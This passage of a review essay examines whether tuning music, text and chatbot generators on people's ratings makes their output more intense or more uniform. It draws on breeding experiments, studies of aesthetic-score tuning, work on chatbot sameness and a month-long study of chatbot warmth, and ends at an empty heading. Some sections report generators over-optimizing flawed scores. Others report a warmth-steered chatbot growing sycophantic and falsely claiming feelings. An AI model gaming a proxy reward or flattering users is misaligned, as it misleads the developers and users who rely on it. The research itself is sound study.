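*Experimental evolution of music styles using automatic composition models* (Nakamura, Kaneko and colleagues, 2023) describes the music experiment closest to repeated tuning, in which the researchers bred whole composition programs. They trained 25 programs on about 10,000 popular songs, then averaged random groups of three to make a first generation of 50. Each program wrote melodies for the same 20 chord progressions and lyrics. About 70 students heard pairs of melodies without knowing which programs wrote them, and picked the one they preferred from each pair.

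The 25 most successful programs survived each generation, and 25 new programs replaced the rest. Each new program's settings were a blend of three parents' settings. A program's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to exp(3r), where r is the share of comparisons it won, so a program that won 72 per cent of its comparisons was about 3.3 times as likely to become a parent as one that won 32 per cent. This has the same form as the tuning formula with β = 1/3.

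New generations appeared every few days, so these listeners could have heard the changing music for weeks. By the eleventh generation, only six lineages survived. Blending would eventually have turned every program into the same average program even with randomly chosen parents, so listeners' choices did not cause all of this narrowing.

The researchers then put programs from the first and tenth generations on a public website, where users compared their melodies blind. In two of the seven main lineages, the tenth-generation program was significantly more popular than its ancestor. Most of these users had presumably not taken part in the breeding, so boredom with the earlier melodies can't explain their preference. The simplest explanation is that the programs in those two lineages improved.

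The other five lineages showed no significant gain with the public. That could be chance, or the students' taste could have moved away from the public's as they listened. Having the students repeat the final comparison would have helped distinguish these explanations. Listeners who had studied harmony also preferred different lineages from those who had not, so pooling their votes hid this difference.

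### Louder records and fewer timbres

Recorded popular music has had a much larger audience, which has listened to it for decades. In *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music*, Serrà, Corral and colleagues (2012) analysed 464,411 recordings from 1955 to 2010. They described every beat by its loudness, combination of pitches and timbre, the tone colour that distinguishes a trumpet from a violin playing the same note. To compare years fairly, they drew samples of a million beats from five-year windows.

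| Feature | What they measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness | median level of the recording | rose from −22 to −13 decibels |
| Dynamic range | gap between the quieter and louder quarters | steady at about 9.5 decibels |
| Timbre | how far common timbres dominate | more dominant since 1965 |
| Pitch combinations | how often each one occurs | almost unchanged |
| Pitch transitions | how densely neighbouring combinations connect | fell from 0.65 to 0.45 |

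The decibel figures for a recording are relative to the loudest signal a digital file can hold, which is 0. The listener's volume setting does not affect them.

Loudness is one of Berlyne's sources of arousal potential, so the first row looks like escalation, while the narrower range of timbres and transitions looks like homogenization. The most common timbres took a larger share over time, but timbres that were common in one period were often uncommon in another. Serrà and colleagues suggest that this turnover could keep listeners from noticing the narrowing.

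Parmer and Ahn (2019), in *Evolution of the Informational Complexity of Contemporary Western Music*, examined about 906,000 songs from the same source and separated out 6,661 hits from the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart. They measured complexity by how hard it is to predict the next moment of a song from the current one. A song that alternates between two chords scores zero, while one where a coin toss decides which of the two comes next scores one bit.

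By this measure, the complexity of timbre rose from 1960 and levelled off after the 1990s, but among hits it stayed almost the same throughout. Loudness became more predictable. Hits in 2010 differed from each other in pitch and rhythm about as much as hits had 50 years earlier. Hits became more alike in loudness, while their similarity in timbre rose in some periods and fell in others.

These findings don't necessarily contradict Serrà and colleagues, because a song can change timbre unpredictably while using only common timbres. But they weaken the general claim that popular songs all sound more alike. Homogenization depends on the feature, the measure and whether the sample includes songs that few people bought.

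Parmer and Ahn also found that hits cluster around medium complexity in pitch, loudness and rhythm, which they regard as evidence for the inverted-U curve. But hits also closely resembled pop songs in general. Record companies may promote songs that follow pop conventions, which would produce the same clustering even if listeners had no preference for medium complexity.

#### Explanations for the rise in loudness

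Serrà and colleagues mention competition as a reason for louder records. At any given volume setting, a louder record stands out from the one before it on the radio, so each record company has a reason to make its records slightly louder than its rivals'. Shoppers compare display televisions in a similar way. Habituation is a poor explanation, because listeners who tire of a quiet recording can turn it up.

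A service that plays every song at the same loudness removes the advantage of being louder. If competition drives the trend toward louder music, music made mainly for such services should stop getting louder. Changes in technology and genre probably matter too. Parmer and Ahn link the growing predictability of loudness partly to newer genres such as hip hop and black metal. New genres can change the average across all music even if no single genre changes.

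Distortion, the fuzzy sound of an overdriven guitar, is a better candidate for escalation. *The cultural evolution of distortion in music* (Bryant and Smaldino, 2025) describes how it increased from accidental effects before the 1950s to fuzz pedals in the 1960s and eventually to music made almost entirely of noise. Listeners can raise loudness with a volume control, but not distortion. Distortion also raises arousal. Bryant and Smaldino review experiments in which people judged ten-second pieces more arousing and more negative when distortion entered halfway through.

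Bryant and Smaldino attribute the increase to group identity. Distortion resembles the harsh sound of a scream, which animals and people find hard to ignore, so outsiders often find distorted music unpleasant. Fans of punk or metal can therefore use it to set themselves apart. Fans do have to get used to the sound, but this habituation makes harsh sounds bearable rather than making mild ones boring.

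They illustrate this with a simulation of two groups that start with slightly different levels of distortion. Members benefit from matching the people they meet, differing from the other group and staying near the level that works best for everyone. When staying near that level matters a lot, both groups settle on it. When it matters less, the groups move apart and stay apart.

In the simulation, rivalry can push groups towards different levels of distortion even when nobody gets bored, much as Klimek and colleagues found for new musical styles. But the groups stop moving once they are far enough apart, so the model doesn't reproduce the long rise in distortion. Bryant and Smaldino suggest that groups could produce this rise if they kept splitting. Their explanation is plausible, but the history they describe would look much the same if fans had grown used to each level of distortion and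 wanted more.

### Music generators tuned on people's choices

*MusicRL* (2024) apparently describes the first audio generator tuned on human choices at a large scale. It tuned MusicLM, which produces music from a written description, in several ways. One version learned from automatic measures of sound quality and fit with the description, and listeners preferred it to MusicLM in 83 per cent of comparisons, leaving out ties. Another learned from a reward model trained on the choices of people who used MusicLM, and won 74 per cent of its comparisons with MusicLM. A version that combined both kinds of reward beat every alternative more than 62 per cent of the time.

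People's choices correlated strongly with how musical the results were. According to *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025), sound quality and fit with the description accounted for only part of what people preferred, so the human data added something the automatic measures missed. But people made those choices while using the original MusicLM, so the choices can't show what people would have wanted after months with the tuned version.

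#### A piano model tuned for enjoyment

More recent work often replaces human raters with Audiobox Aesthetics, a program from Meta that predicts how listeners would rate a recording. Meta trained it on ten-second clips that people rated on four scales: production quality, production complexity, content enjoyment and content usefulness. Production complexity is the number of components in the sound, so it partly measures arousal potential.

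In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) used the predicted enjoyment score to tune a small generator of piano music. The generator writes notes, another program plays them with a sampled piano, and Audiobox scores the recording. After 200 rounds of training, the music had more notes, more of them at once, and fewer silent beats. Its pitch and loudness ranges were wider, though its notes were softer on average.

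Most of these changes raise complexity, so a single round of tuning on frozen ratings moved the music in the same direction as escalation would. Some of the change, though, fixed an obvious fault in the untuned model, which sometimes produced very few notes or none.

Fourteen listeners rated excerpts from both versions without knowing which was which. The tuned version scored about 1.2 points higher out of 10, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). Jonason and colleagues had excluded the silent excerpts, so those can't account for the gain. All the listeners were researchers in one computer science department, and they heard only about ten seconds of each piece, so the result may not hold for other people or for whole pieces.

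Audiobox also scores only ten seconds of audio at a time. A pattern that sounds pleasant for ten seconds would keep its high score if the generator repeated it for three minutes, even if listeners got bored. Scoring pictures separately causes a similar problem across a set of pictures, but in music it can occur within a single piece.

Changes that have little to do with composition can easily raise the predicted score. In a small test, playing the same notes with a different sampled piano raised predicted enjoyment from 5.3 to 6.6. The tuned model's pieces often scored higher than real performances, which included Vladimir Ashkenazy playing Chopin (7.60) and a piece by John Cage for a piano with objects between its strings (5.96). Jonason and colleagues treat these higher scores as a limitation of the score itself.

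They then trained for much longer, 1,000 rounds, and in one run removed the penalty for moving away from the base model. Predicted enjoyment rose further, but variety collapsed. To show this, they averaged the notes of 1,000 pieces. Averaging varied pieces produces a blur, but the average of the heavily tuned pieces had distinct patterns because many used the same notes at the same moments. Listeners rated only the moderately tuned version, so nobody knows whether the heavily tuned pieces sounded better individually.

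#### Complexity as a side effect

Full songs show a similar rise in complexity. *MuseCritic* (2026) tuned a song generator on the average of five predicted aesthetic scores, and Audiobox then rated the generator's songs higher on all four scales. The largest gains were 0.15 for production complexity and 0.12 for enjoyment.

Added complexity of this size could be a side effect of tuning rather than a result of listeners' taste. *Towards Hallucination-Free Music* (2025) tuned a song generator to stop it singing the wrong words. Production complexity rose by 0.07 to 0.19, depending on the method, while enjoyment stayed the same or fell by 0.05. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different generators.

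*JAM* (2025) tuned a song generator over several rounds using preference data built from aesthetic scores, which makes it a natural place to look for escalation. Predicted production quality rose from 7.59 to 8.06, and the score labelled PC also rose. The paper describes PC as "perceived coherence", but in Audiobox, the scoring program, it stands for production complexity. The rise presented as greater coherence is therefore a rise in predicted complexity. It still isn't evidence of habituation, because the scoring program doesn't habituate to the music it scores.

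#### What automatic scores miss

A higher predicted score may not mean better music. *CoTTAGE* (2026) compared Audiobox's four scales with people's ratings of the overall quality of generated audio. None correlated strongly with the ratings, and the scale that correlated best differed between collections. *SCORE* (2025) generated several recordings for each request and kept the one with the highest production quality score. This raised all the Audiobox scores by about 10 per cent, but on a separate test the recordings fitted their descriptions worse than those made without this selection. As when ReNO adjusted faces, raising a flawed score did damage even though the generator was not trained on it.

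Reward models may also favour some genres. The one in *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) tends to score classical, jazz and pop above electronic and experimental music. This bias may do little harm if a user asks for techno, because every candidate is techno and the model ranks pairs from lower-scoring genres about as accurately as others. But if the user asks only for "something to study to", tuning on such scores would favour piano and jazz over electronic music. Across many users, that could make the generator's music sound alike, even if each piece were pleasant.

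None of these tuned generators learned from listeners who had grown used to its tuned music. MusicRL used choices people made with the original model, and the later systems used programs that predict taste. The breeding experiments collected new ratings as the music changed, but most DarwinTunes raters heard only a couple of minutes of it. The students in Nakamura and colleagues' experiment probably heard much more, and tracking each student's choices across generations could show whether their taste shifted as they listened.

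## Creative text tuned on readers' choices

Developers tune chatbots on readers' choices much as they tune image and music generators. A request for a joke or a poem has no single right answer, so a chatbot could respond differently every time. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on such requests and concluded that their answers vary very little, even between chatbots from different companies.

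### Fifty answers to the same request

Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended requests from WildChat, a record of real conversations with chatbots. They chose 100 for close study, including requests for a metaphor about time and a motto for a self-help page. They tested more than 70 models and report detailed results for 25. For each of those 25, they generated 50 responses to each of the 100 requests, at settings that allow a good deal of randomness.

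The researchers compared the answers using a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Some answers matched word for word. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen produced the same nine-word motto, and two companies' models both described a phone case as "sleek, without compromising".

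The researchers also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request and picked out the 50 most similar. These came from about eight different models on average, so asking several chatbots may add less variety than a user would expect.

For comparison, answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues caution that this range only gives a sense of the scale, because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and some vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Depending on how they identified the ideas, 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as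 often. The sameness is therefore real, but two answers with a similarity of 0.8 don't necessarily make the same point.

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the study's best-known example, in which metaphors about time form two groups, rivers and weavers. In the study's own data, 90 per cent of the answers from 43 models mention a river and only 3 per cent mention weaving. One metaphor dominates and many others are rare, so the answers look more homogeneous than the study described. But time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

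Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. Comparing time to a river is at least as old as Heraclitus, and people might do it as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but they did not use the paid participants' answers because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

### Reward models where readers disagree

Jiang and colleagues then collected 31,250 human judgments of the answers, with 25 people judging each answer or pair of answers. People often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Their average ratings matched the scores of six leading reward models less well when people disagreed or found the answers about equally good.

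Some of this drop is statistical. When several answers have nearly the same average rating, chance accounts for more of the differences between their ratings, so even a perfect reward model would predict those differences less well. But errors in scoring equally good answers greatly affect variety. Suppose readers like two poems equally and the reward model scores one of them 0.5 higher. With β at 0.25, tuning makes that poem about seven times as common as the other.

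The 25 judgments show how much people differ, but not why. Jiang and colleagues did not compare people who had read a lot of chatbot prose with people who had read little, so their data can't show whether experienced readers were tired of rivers.

### A bonus for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters cause much of the sameness by favouring text that sounds typical. They cite the mere exposure effect and evidence that people find easily read statements more convincing, but they do not appeal to boredom.

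They split the reward for an answer y into two parts:

r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y)

Here u(y) is how good the answer is, p(y) is its probability under the base model, and α (alpha) is the size of the bonus for typical text. The base model learned from a vast amount of writing, so its probabilities serve as a measure of how typical an answer is. Putting this reward into the tuning formula from earlier gives

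q(y) = p(y) × exp(u(y)/β) × exp(α log p(y)/β) / Z

The last exponential is the same as p(y) raised to the power α/β, so

q(y) = p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β) / Z

If several answers are equally good, the middle term is the same for all of them, so only the power matters. Any positive α makes the power greater than one, which increases the lead of the answers that were already common.

As an invented example, suppose a base model produces three equally good jokes about coffee 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time, and let α be 0.5 and β be 0.25, so that the power is 3. The table shows two rounds of tuning, each anchored to the latest model. In the last column, raters have got used to the tuned model's jokes before they rate again, so the bonus depends on how common each joke is now.

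| Joke | Base model | After one round | After two, frozen ratings | After two, renewed ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coffee got mugged | 50% | 78% | 92% | 99% |
| Sad coffee is "depresso" | 30% | 17% | 7% | 1% |
| Cold brew took a gap year | 20% | 5% | 1% | 0.03% |

In the second round, the power rises from 3 to 5 if the ratings are frozen, but to 9 if they are renewed, because raters then reward the tendencies that the model acquired in the first round. If mere exposure drives the bonus, collecting fresh ratings from regular users would speed up homogenization. Boredom would have the opposite effect, because raters who had heard the mugging joke too often would penalize it, making α negative and allowing the rarer jokes to recover. Song and Elgammal's reward for improbable pictures is the special case in which α is −1.

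#### How large the bonus is

The researchers estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness rating, people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each ±0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of being rated more helpful.

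These figures do not fit directly into the formula, because the researchers measured typicality as an average per token (a word or piece of a word), whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the per-token average is equivalent to 0.0057 in the formula, which gives a power of only about 1.02 when β is 0.25. The power would be higher for short jokes or with a lighter penalty. The estimate is therefore good evidence that raters lean towards typical text, but it only weakly supports the claim that this lean explains most of the lost variety.

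Typical text may also be better in ways that a correctness rating misses, such as clarity. HelpSteer's raters were judging helpfulness, and people looking for help often want a conventional answer. *Verbalized Sampling* compares answers, not raters with different histories, so it doesn't show that exposure produced the preference.

### Asking for several answers at once

The paper's remedy, which gives it its name, is to change the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. A heavily tuned model's most likely answer is one particular joke under the ordinary prompt and a varied list under the new one. On poems, stories and jokes, the new prompt produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from ordinary prompting, by a measure based on embeddings.

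The researchers also followed Tulu, a family of open models with 70 billion parameters, through its training. With ordinary prompts, variety fell from 22.5 per cent in the base model to 5.3 per cent after training on readers' choices. With the new prompt it was about 15 per cent, which the paper describes as recovering 66.8 per cent of the base model's variety. That figure counts the 5.3 per cent that remained with ordinary prompts, so the new prompt restored a little over half of what training had removed.

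People also noticed the difference. Thirty raters judged pairs of outputs for each kind of writing, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Scores rose from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes, from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems and from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories. However, asking for five jokes without probabilities scored 2.93, so most of the benefit for jokes may come from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that asking for probabilities did about as well as, and sometimes worse than, asking the model to list all the answers it could.

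Other prompts have a weaker effect. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid whatever metaphor most language models would choose. The wording became more varied, and the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

Since a prompt can bring back rare answers, tuning has made them less likely without erasing them, so turnover remains possible.

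### Stories before and after tuning

Jokes are short, but much of what people enjoy in fiction depends on how a story develops. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the openings of 3,353 human stories, most of them from *The New Yorker*, and compared the models' continuations with the originals. They used four versions of OLMo, an open model with 32 billion parameters: the base model and the versions saved after each of three later training stages. Those stages trained the model on example answers, then on preferred and rejected answers, and finally with rewards for answers a program can check.

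The table compares the people, the base model and the final model on the *New Yorker* stories. A program labelled the main emotion of each sentence. Unevenness of topic is high when a story stays on one subject and then jumps to another, and low when the topic shifts in equal steps.

| Measure | Human authors | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences showing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
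| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Unevenness of topic | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.52 |

Surprise and conflict are sources of arousal potential, so tuning moved these stories in the opposite direction to escalation. It also made them more alike. The amount of surprise and conflict differed by up to 17.8 percentage points among the three collections of human stories, but by only 3.3 among the final model's continuations of them. Given half of a story, the model continued literary short stories in much the same way as amateur ones.

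Berlyne's curve could explain part of the drop. The base model's continuations are more melodramatic than human fiction, and if that puts them past the curve's peak for most readers, raters should prefer something calmer. But OLMo's final version is much calmer than the human fiction, which is harder to explain this way. Three other model families also became less intense with tuning, though they ended closer to the human level. Li and colleagues did not ask readers which stories they liked, so nobody knows where the peak lies.

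Readers' choices don't explain all of the loss of variety. Variation in style fell from 6.0 to 0.84 when OLMo learned from example answers, before any training on preferences, and from 0.84 to 0.49 when it trained on preferred and rejected answers. The first drop is hard to interpret because the researchers gave the base model only the story's opening but gave the later versions an instruction to continue it. The second drop, between two versions that both received the instruction, is still large.

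#### Training that rewards variety

Developers can try to keep more variety during training. Li and colleagues describe one approach that trains the model on pairs in which the preferred answer is both good and rare, and another that gives more weight to good answers that differ from the rest. *PRISM* (2026) lists further methods that reward rare outcomes or differences in meaning while the model generates answers.

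In the formula above, a bonus for rarity counteracts the bonus for typical text. If the rarity bonus has weight γ (gamma), the power becomes 1 + (α − γ)/β. Setting γ equal to α restores the base model's proportions among equally good answers, and a larger γ makes rare answers more common than they were before tuning. Many rare sentences are rare because they make no sense, so these methods also require the answer to be good.

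*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) takes another approach, passing the text back and forth between a base model and a tuned one. The resulting stories were comparable in quality to the tuned model's own stories but varied more in their turning points and in how exciting they were. Pairs of tuned models scored lower on a separate test of variety, so the benefit seems to come from the base model and not from alternating between two models.

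Comparisons with base models can make tuning look worse than it is, because a base model's variety includes a lot of bad writing. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) cites work in which models tuned on preferences outperformed base models when quality counted as well as variety. A user who asks for ten openings for a novel may get more usable ones from the tuned model.

### Sameness from before the ratings

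Fortier and colleagues studied when in training the sameness begins. They gave open models the same 100 requests that Jiang and colleagues used. They found that answers were already very similar after the models had learned from example answers, and that training on preferences made them only a little more similar.

They then tested whether those examples were responsible by training a base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which involved time or a river. The trained model still favoured a particular comparison for time and for three of the four other topics they tried. In another run, they added one example comparing time to a sandwich, but the model did not use it and compared time to a river in 48 per cent of its metaphors about time. The model began to use an unlikely food metaphor only when the training data included five to seven copies of it.

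Even without later training, a base model can converge on one metaphor if given a certain kind of prompt. With a plain prompt, it compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When Fortier and colleagues put a cheerful phrase in front, of the kind a chatbot uses to begin an answer, one base model compared time to a river in 87 per cent of its metaphors, and two others compared it to a thief in 85 and 76 per cent of theirs. They conclude that the sameness is latent in the base model, and that later training reveals and strengthens it.

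The conclusion fits rivers, since people have written about the river of time for thousands of years, but it doesn't fit the name Elias. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) generated 20,000 stories with four current models and found that 88.3 per cent used words from a list of 11. The list includes the names Elias, Mara and Elara, along with lighthouses, clockmakers and librarians. These words are uncommon in published fiction and in base models' training text, but Hamilton and Mimno found them in preference data that all four developers had probably used.

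Stories of this kind are a minority even in the data used after base training, much of which is fan fiction and adult material. Models learn some habits in base training and others later, and even a small dataset can evidently have a large effect. This is compatible with the sandwich experiment, where a handful of repeated examples taught the model to say something it would not have said otherwise.

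*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared versions of OLMo that went through the same sequence of training stages with different data. The versions lost different amounts of variety, which supports the view that the data matter as much as the method.

Developers also train models on text written by other models, because human examples are expensive, so a verbal habit can spread between models just as a glossy look can. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this and shared data sources may explain why different companies' models write alike, but they could not test it because the companies keep their training data secret. If Elias reached four developers' models through one popular dataset, his success is very weak evidence of what readers enjoy.

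### Long answers and public votes

Escalation in text would probably mean answers becoming longer, more heavily formatted or more ornate with each version. Public voting gives developers a reason to make these changes. On Chatbot Arena, the text counterpart of the picture votes described earlier, people see two chatbots' answers side by side and choose one. A long answer with headings and bold type may look more thorough than a short one, especially to someone who doesn't finish either.

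In 2024 the site's operators introduced a version of the ranking that adjusts for length and formatting, and some models known for long, heavily formatted answers dropped. The adjustment adds a term for style to the standard model of choices:

log odds that A wins = s(A) − s(B) + b × (style of A − style of B)

The votes determine both the scores s and the weight b. Suppose one chatbot wins 60 per cent of its votes (log odds of about 0.41), and its extra length accounts for 0.30 of that log odds. If the answers were equally long, its expected share would be only about 53 per cent.

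A positive b shows that voters favour longer answers at the time of voting, but not that they want longer answers than they used to, which escalation requires. A fixed taste for detail would also reward longer answers, up to a point. If that taste follows an inverted-U curve, extra length should stop helping once answers are already long, whereas voters who have got used to long answers should keep choosing the longer of the two. Comparing first-time voters with regulars, as suggested earlier for pictures, would be an even better test. The adjustment uses neither test.

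Heavy formatting can also come from training that doesn't use readers' votes. Fortier and colleagues noticed more bold type after the last stage of training, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct. The program doesn't score formatting, so this increase looks like a side effect.

Evidence of more ornate prose comes mainly from scientific papers, which many researchers now write with a chatbot's help. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) analysed 44 years of papers from a leading conference on how people use computers. Since chatbots appeared, the papers' wording has become denser and their vocabulary wider, and neither trend had reversed by 2026. This is the closest the text studies come to showing escalation. But growing use of the same chatbot among researchers would produce the same rise, even if the chatbot never changed and nobody got bored.

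### The rise and fall of "delve"

The same papers show something that looks more like turnover. To find the words chatbots overuse, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) had ChatGPT summarise 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020 and then write new abstracts from the summaries. "Delve" and "intricate" were among the words that were more frequent in ChatGPT's versions and had also spiked in real papers without an obvious reason. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found "delve" in 0.46 per cent of publications in one large database in 2022 and in 4.3 per cent in 2024.

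*Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) dates the peak of "delve" and "showcasing" to the first three months of 2024, after which their use declined. In the conference papers, 11 of 17 such words had more than doubled in frequency by 2024 compared with 2021 and 2022. By 2026, only six words were at more than double their 2021 and 2022 level, and seven of the original 11 had fallen below it.

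Geng and Trotta think writers began to avoid these words once the words became known as signs of AI. They argue that if newer models had caused the decline, it would have come later. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* favors the explanation that newer models stopped producing the words, because writers hiding their use of AI should have dropped all of them and did not.

I think the seven words that fell below their old level support Geng and Trotta's explanation. If models had only stopped adding "delve", its frequency should have returned to its pre-chatbot level. A fall below that level suggests that people who used to write the word themselves have stopped, unless newer models also remove it when they polish a draft. Both could have happened, with writers reacting first and developers later.

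Either way, this is weak evidence that readers had tired of the word. A researcher may delete "delve" because a reviewer might take it for a sign of cheating, while still thinking it a good verb. Similarly, people may object to waxy portraits because they dislike AI rather than because they are tired of the style. If readers were bored with the word, those who had seen it most often would like it least, even if nobody had told them where it came from.

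The wider style has also persisted after its most famous word declined. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) tracked 20 words that chatbots favour. Their combined share of the words in abstracts rose from 0.24 per cent in 2015 to 0.55 per cent in 2025, and their share in the body of the papers rose by about the same proportion. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), which covers 1.8 million articles, found that the share of abstracts with no marker words fell from 67 to 46 per cent after ChatGPT's release. Writers seem to have replaced a few notorious words and kept the rest of the vocabulary.

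These word counts come from what authors published and involved no raters. The experiments on jokes, metaphors and stories did use raters, but did not track how much chatbot text they had already read. To find out whether people tire of a chatbot's style, researchers would need to follow the same users over time, as they have in studies of chatbot warmth.

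## How ratings of a generator change over a month of use

People who predict escalation usually assume that users who get used to a generator's style will want a stronger version of it. To test this, researchers have to control the strength of the style and ask the same people about it repeatedly. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) did this for a chatbot's warmth. Nearly 2,000 people talked to the chatbot every weekday for four weeks and rated it after each conversation.

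### Setting the dose of warmth

The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model. Each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another such list, which researchers add at one layer to change how the model behaves:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's original numbers, v is the steering vector and λ (lambda) is the dose. The researchers trained v on about 16,000 examples pairing a warm answer with a cold one, so adding it makes warm answers more likely and subtracting it makes cold ones more likely. At high doses, the chatbot joked, confided in the user and claimed to have feelings and experiences. In a preliminary test with 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with the dose, and the answers stayed almost as coherent.

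The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. In automated tests over a slightly wider range of doses, the sycophancy score rose from 37 to 89 per cent, so people may have been reacting partly to flattery.

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults who matched the census on age, gender and race. They randomly assigned each person to a dose of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for the whole month, with about 400 people at each dose. They also randomised whether people discussed personal wellbeing or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

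Each person had 20 conversations of five to ten minutes. After each one, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they liked the chatbot, how engaging it was and how helpful it was. About 91 per cent of those who began the conversations reached the last day. The researchers paid them, so people who got bored had a reason to stay that Midjourney's subscribers don't have.

### How the ratings changed

Over the month, people rated the warm versions of the chatbot (doses of 0.5 and 1) an average of 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones (−0.5 and −1). Ratings followed an inverted U, peaking at a dose of 0.5 and falling at a dose of 1.

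This curve may have a different cause from Berlyne's. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop at high doses to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that claims to have had a childhood may put people off because the claim is false, even if it doesn't overstimulate them. A survey before the experiment found that 44 per cent were sceptical about warm, humanlike AI and 56 per cent were enthusiastic, so the curve may also average over people with different tastes. Each person tried only one dose, so the ratings can't show whether any individual's liking followed an inverted U.

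In the first session, the warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19.

People rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful on average, and the difference between them did not change significantly over the month. So warmth's appeal did not fade just because people tired of the survey and rated everything lower. Helpfulness ratings from people who discussed their wellbeing did fall by 0.28 points a session relative to those from people who discussed policy.

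#### Whether people wanted more warmth

Escalation requires the best-liked dose to rise. Kirk and colleagues report a best-liked dose of 0.5 for the whole month, not for each session, but their results allow a rough calculation. Their statistical model assumes that each session changes the expected rating in proportion to the dose. Based on the slopes above, the change is about −0.24 points per session for each unit of λ. Between the first session and the last, a dose of 1 therefore lost about 2.3 points relative to a dose of 0.5.

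By this calculation, the best-liked dose stayed the same or fell. That fits the researchers' conclusion that too much warmth backfires, especially over longer periods. But the calculation assumes a straight line, so it relies partly on the cold versions. Comparing doses 0.5 and 1 directly in each week would be better evidence.

A deeper problem is that the month's results also fit the theory behind escalation. In the earlier worked example, raters like pictures one step more intense than they are used to, and the reward is −(x − a − 1)²/2. Suppose one group always sees pictures of intensity 1, another always sees pictures of intensity −1, and both start out used to 0. The first group's reward starts at 0 and the second's at −2. Once both groups have fully adapted, both rewards are −0.5. Ratings of the more intense pictures have fallen and ratings of the less intense ones have risen, as they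 did for warm and cold chatbots. Yet raters in both groups now want pictures one step more intense than the ones they see.

The experiment therefore provides no evidence that people came to want more warmth, but it can't rule this out, because nobody who had spent a month with one dose got to choose another. In the preliminary study, people talked to four versions at once and ranked them by preference. Repeating this ranking with regular users at the end of the month would show whether those used to a dose of 0.5 now preferred a dose of 1.

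A simple mere-exposure effect fits the results less well, because it predicts that ratings of the warm versions should also have risen. But individuals varied a lot. When the researchers fitted a trend to each person's ratings, about 45 per cent of people had come to like their chatbot more and felt sadder when the week's conversations ended.

#### More conversations or warmer ones

Some results show growing demand. People's sadness about the week's conversations ending rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with warmer versions, but most of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose access. At the end of the month, people who had used warm versions were also more likely than those who had used cold ones to say they would seek companionship from AI in future, by 5.8 points out of 100.

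These measures concern how much people want to use a chatbot, which may increase without them wanting it to be warmer. Intentions to seek companionship were also highest at a dose of 0.5, not in the warmest version.

By the last session, warmth had lost about three fifths of its original advantage in the ratings. Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings from single conversations, which developers typically use for training, overestimate how much people will like warmth in the long run. They never retuned the chatbot on the later ratings, but a developer who did so would have had less reason to add warmth. This evidence suggests that collecting ratings from regular users would slow a drift towards warmth that began with training on a fixed set of ratings from new users.

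Chatbots outside the experiment have been getting warmer. The researchers had GPT-4.1 score answers from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and warmth rose by about 0.95 points a year on a scale from 1 to 10. This rise could reflect escalation or developers tuning towards a fixed taste, because the typical 2025 model corresponded to a dose of only 0.28, still below the best-liked dose of 0.5. Scoring newer models the same way would show whether warmth levels off around 0.5 or keeps rising, although over-optimization, as well as escalation, could carry it past that point.

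### Tiring of pictures and melodies

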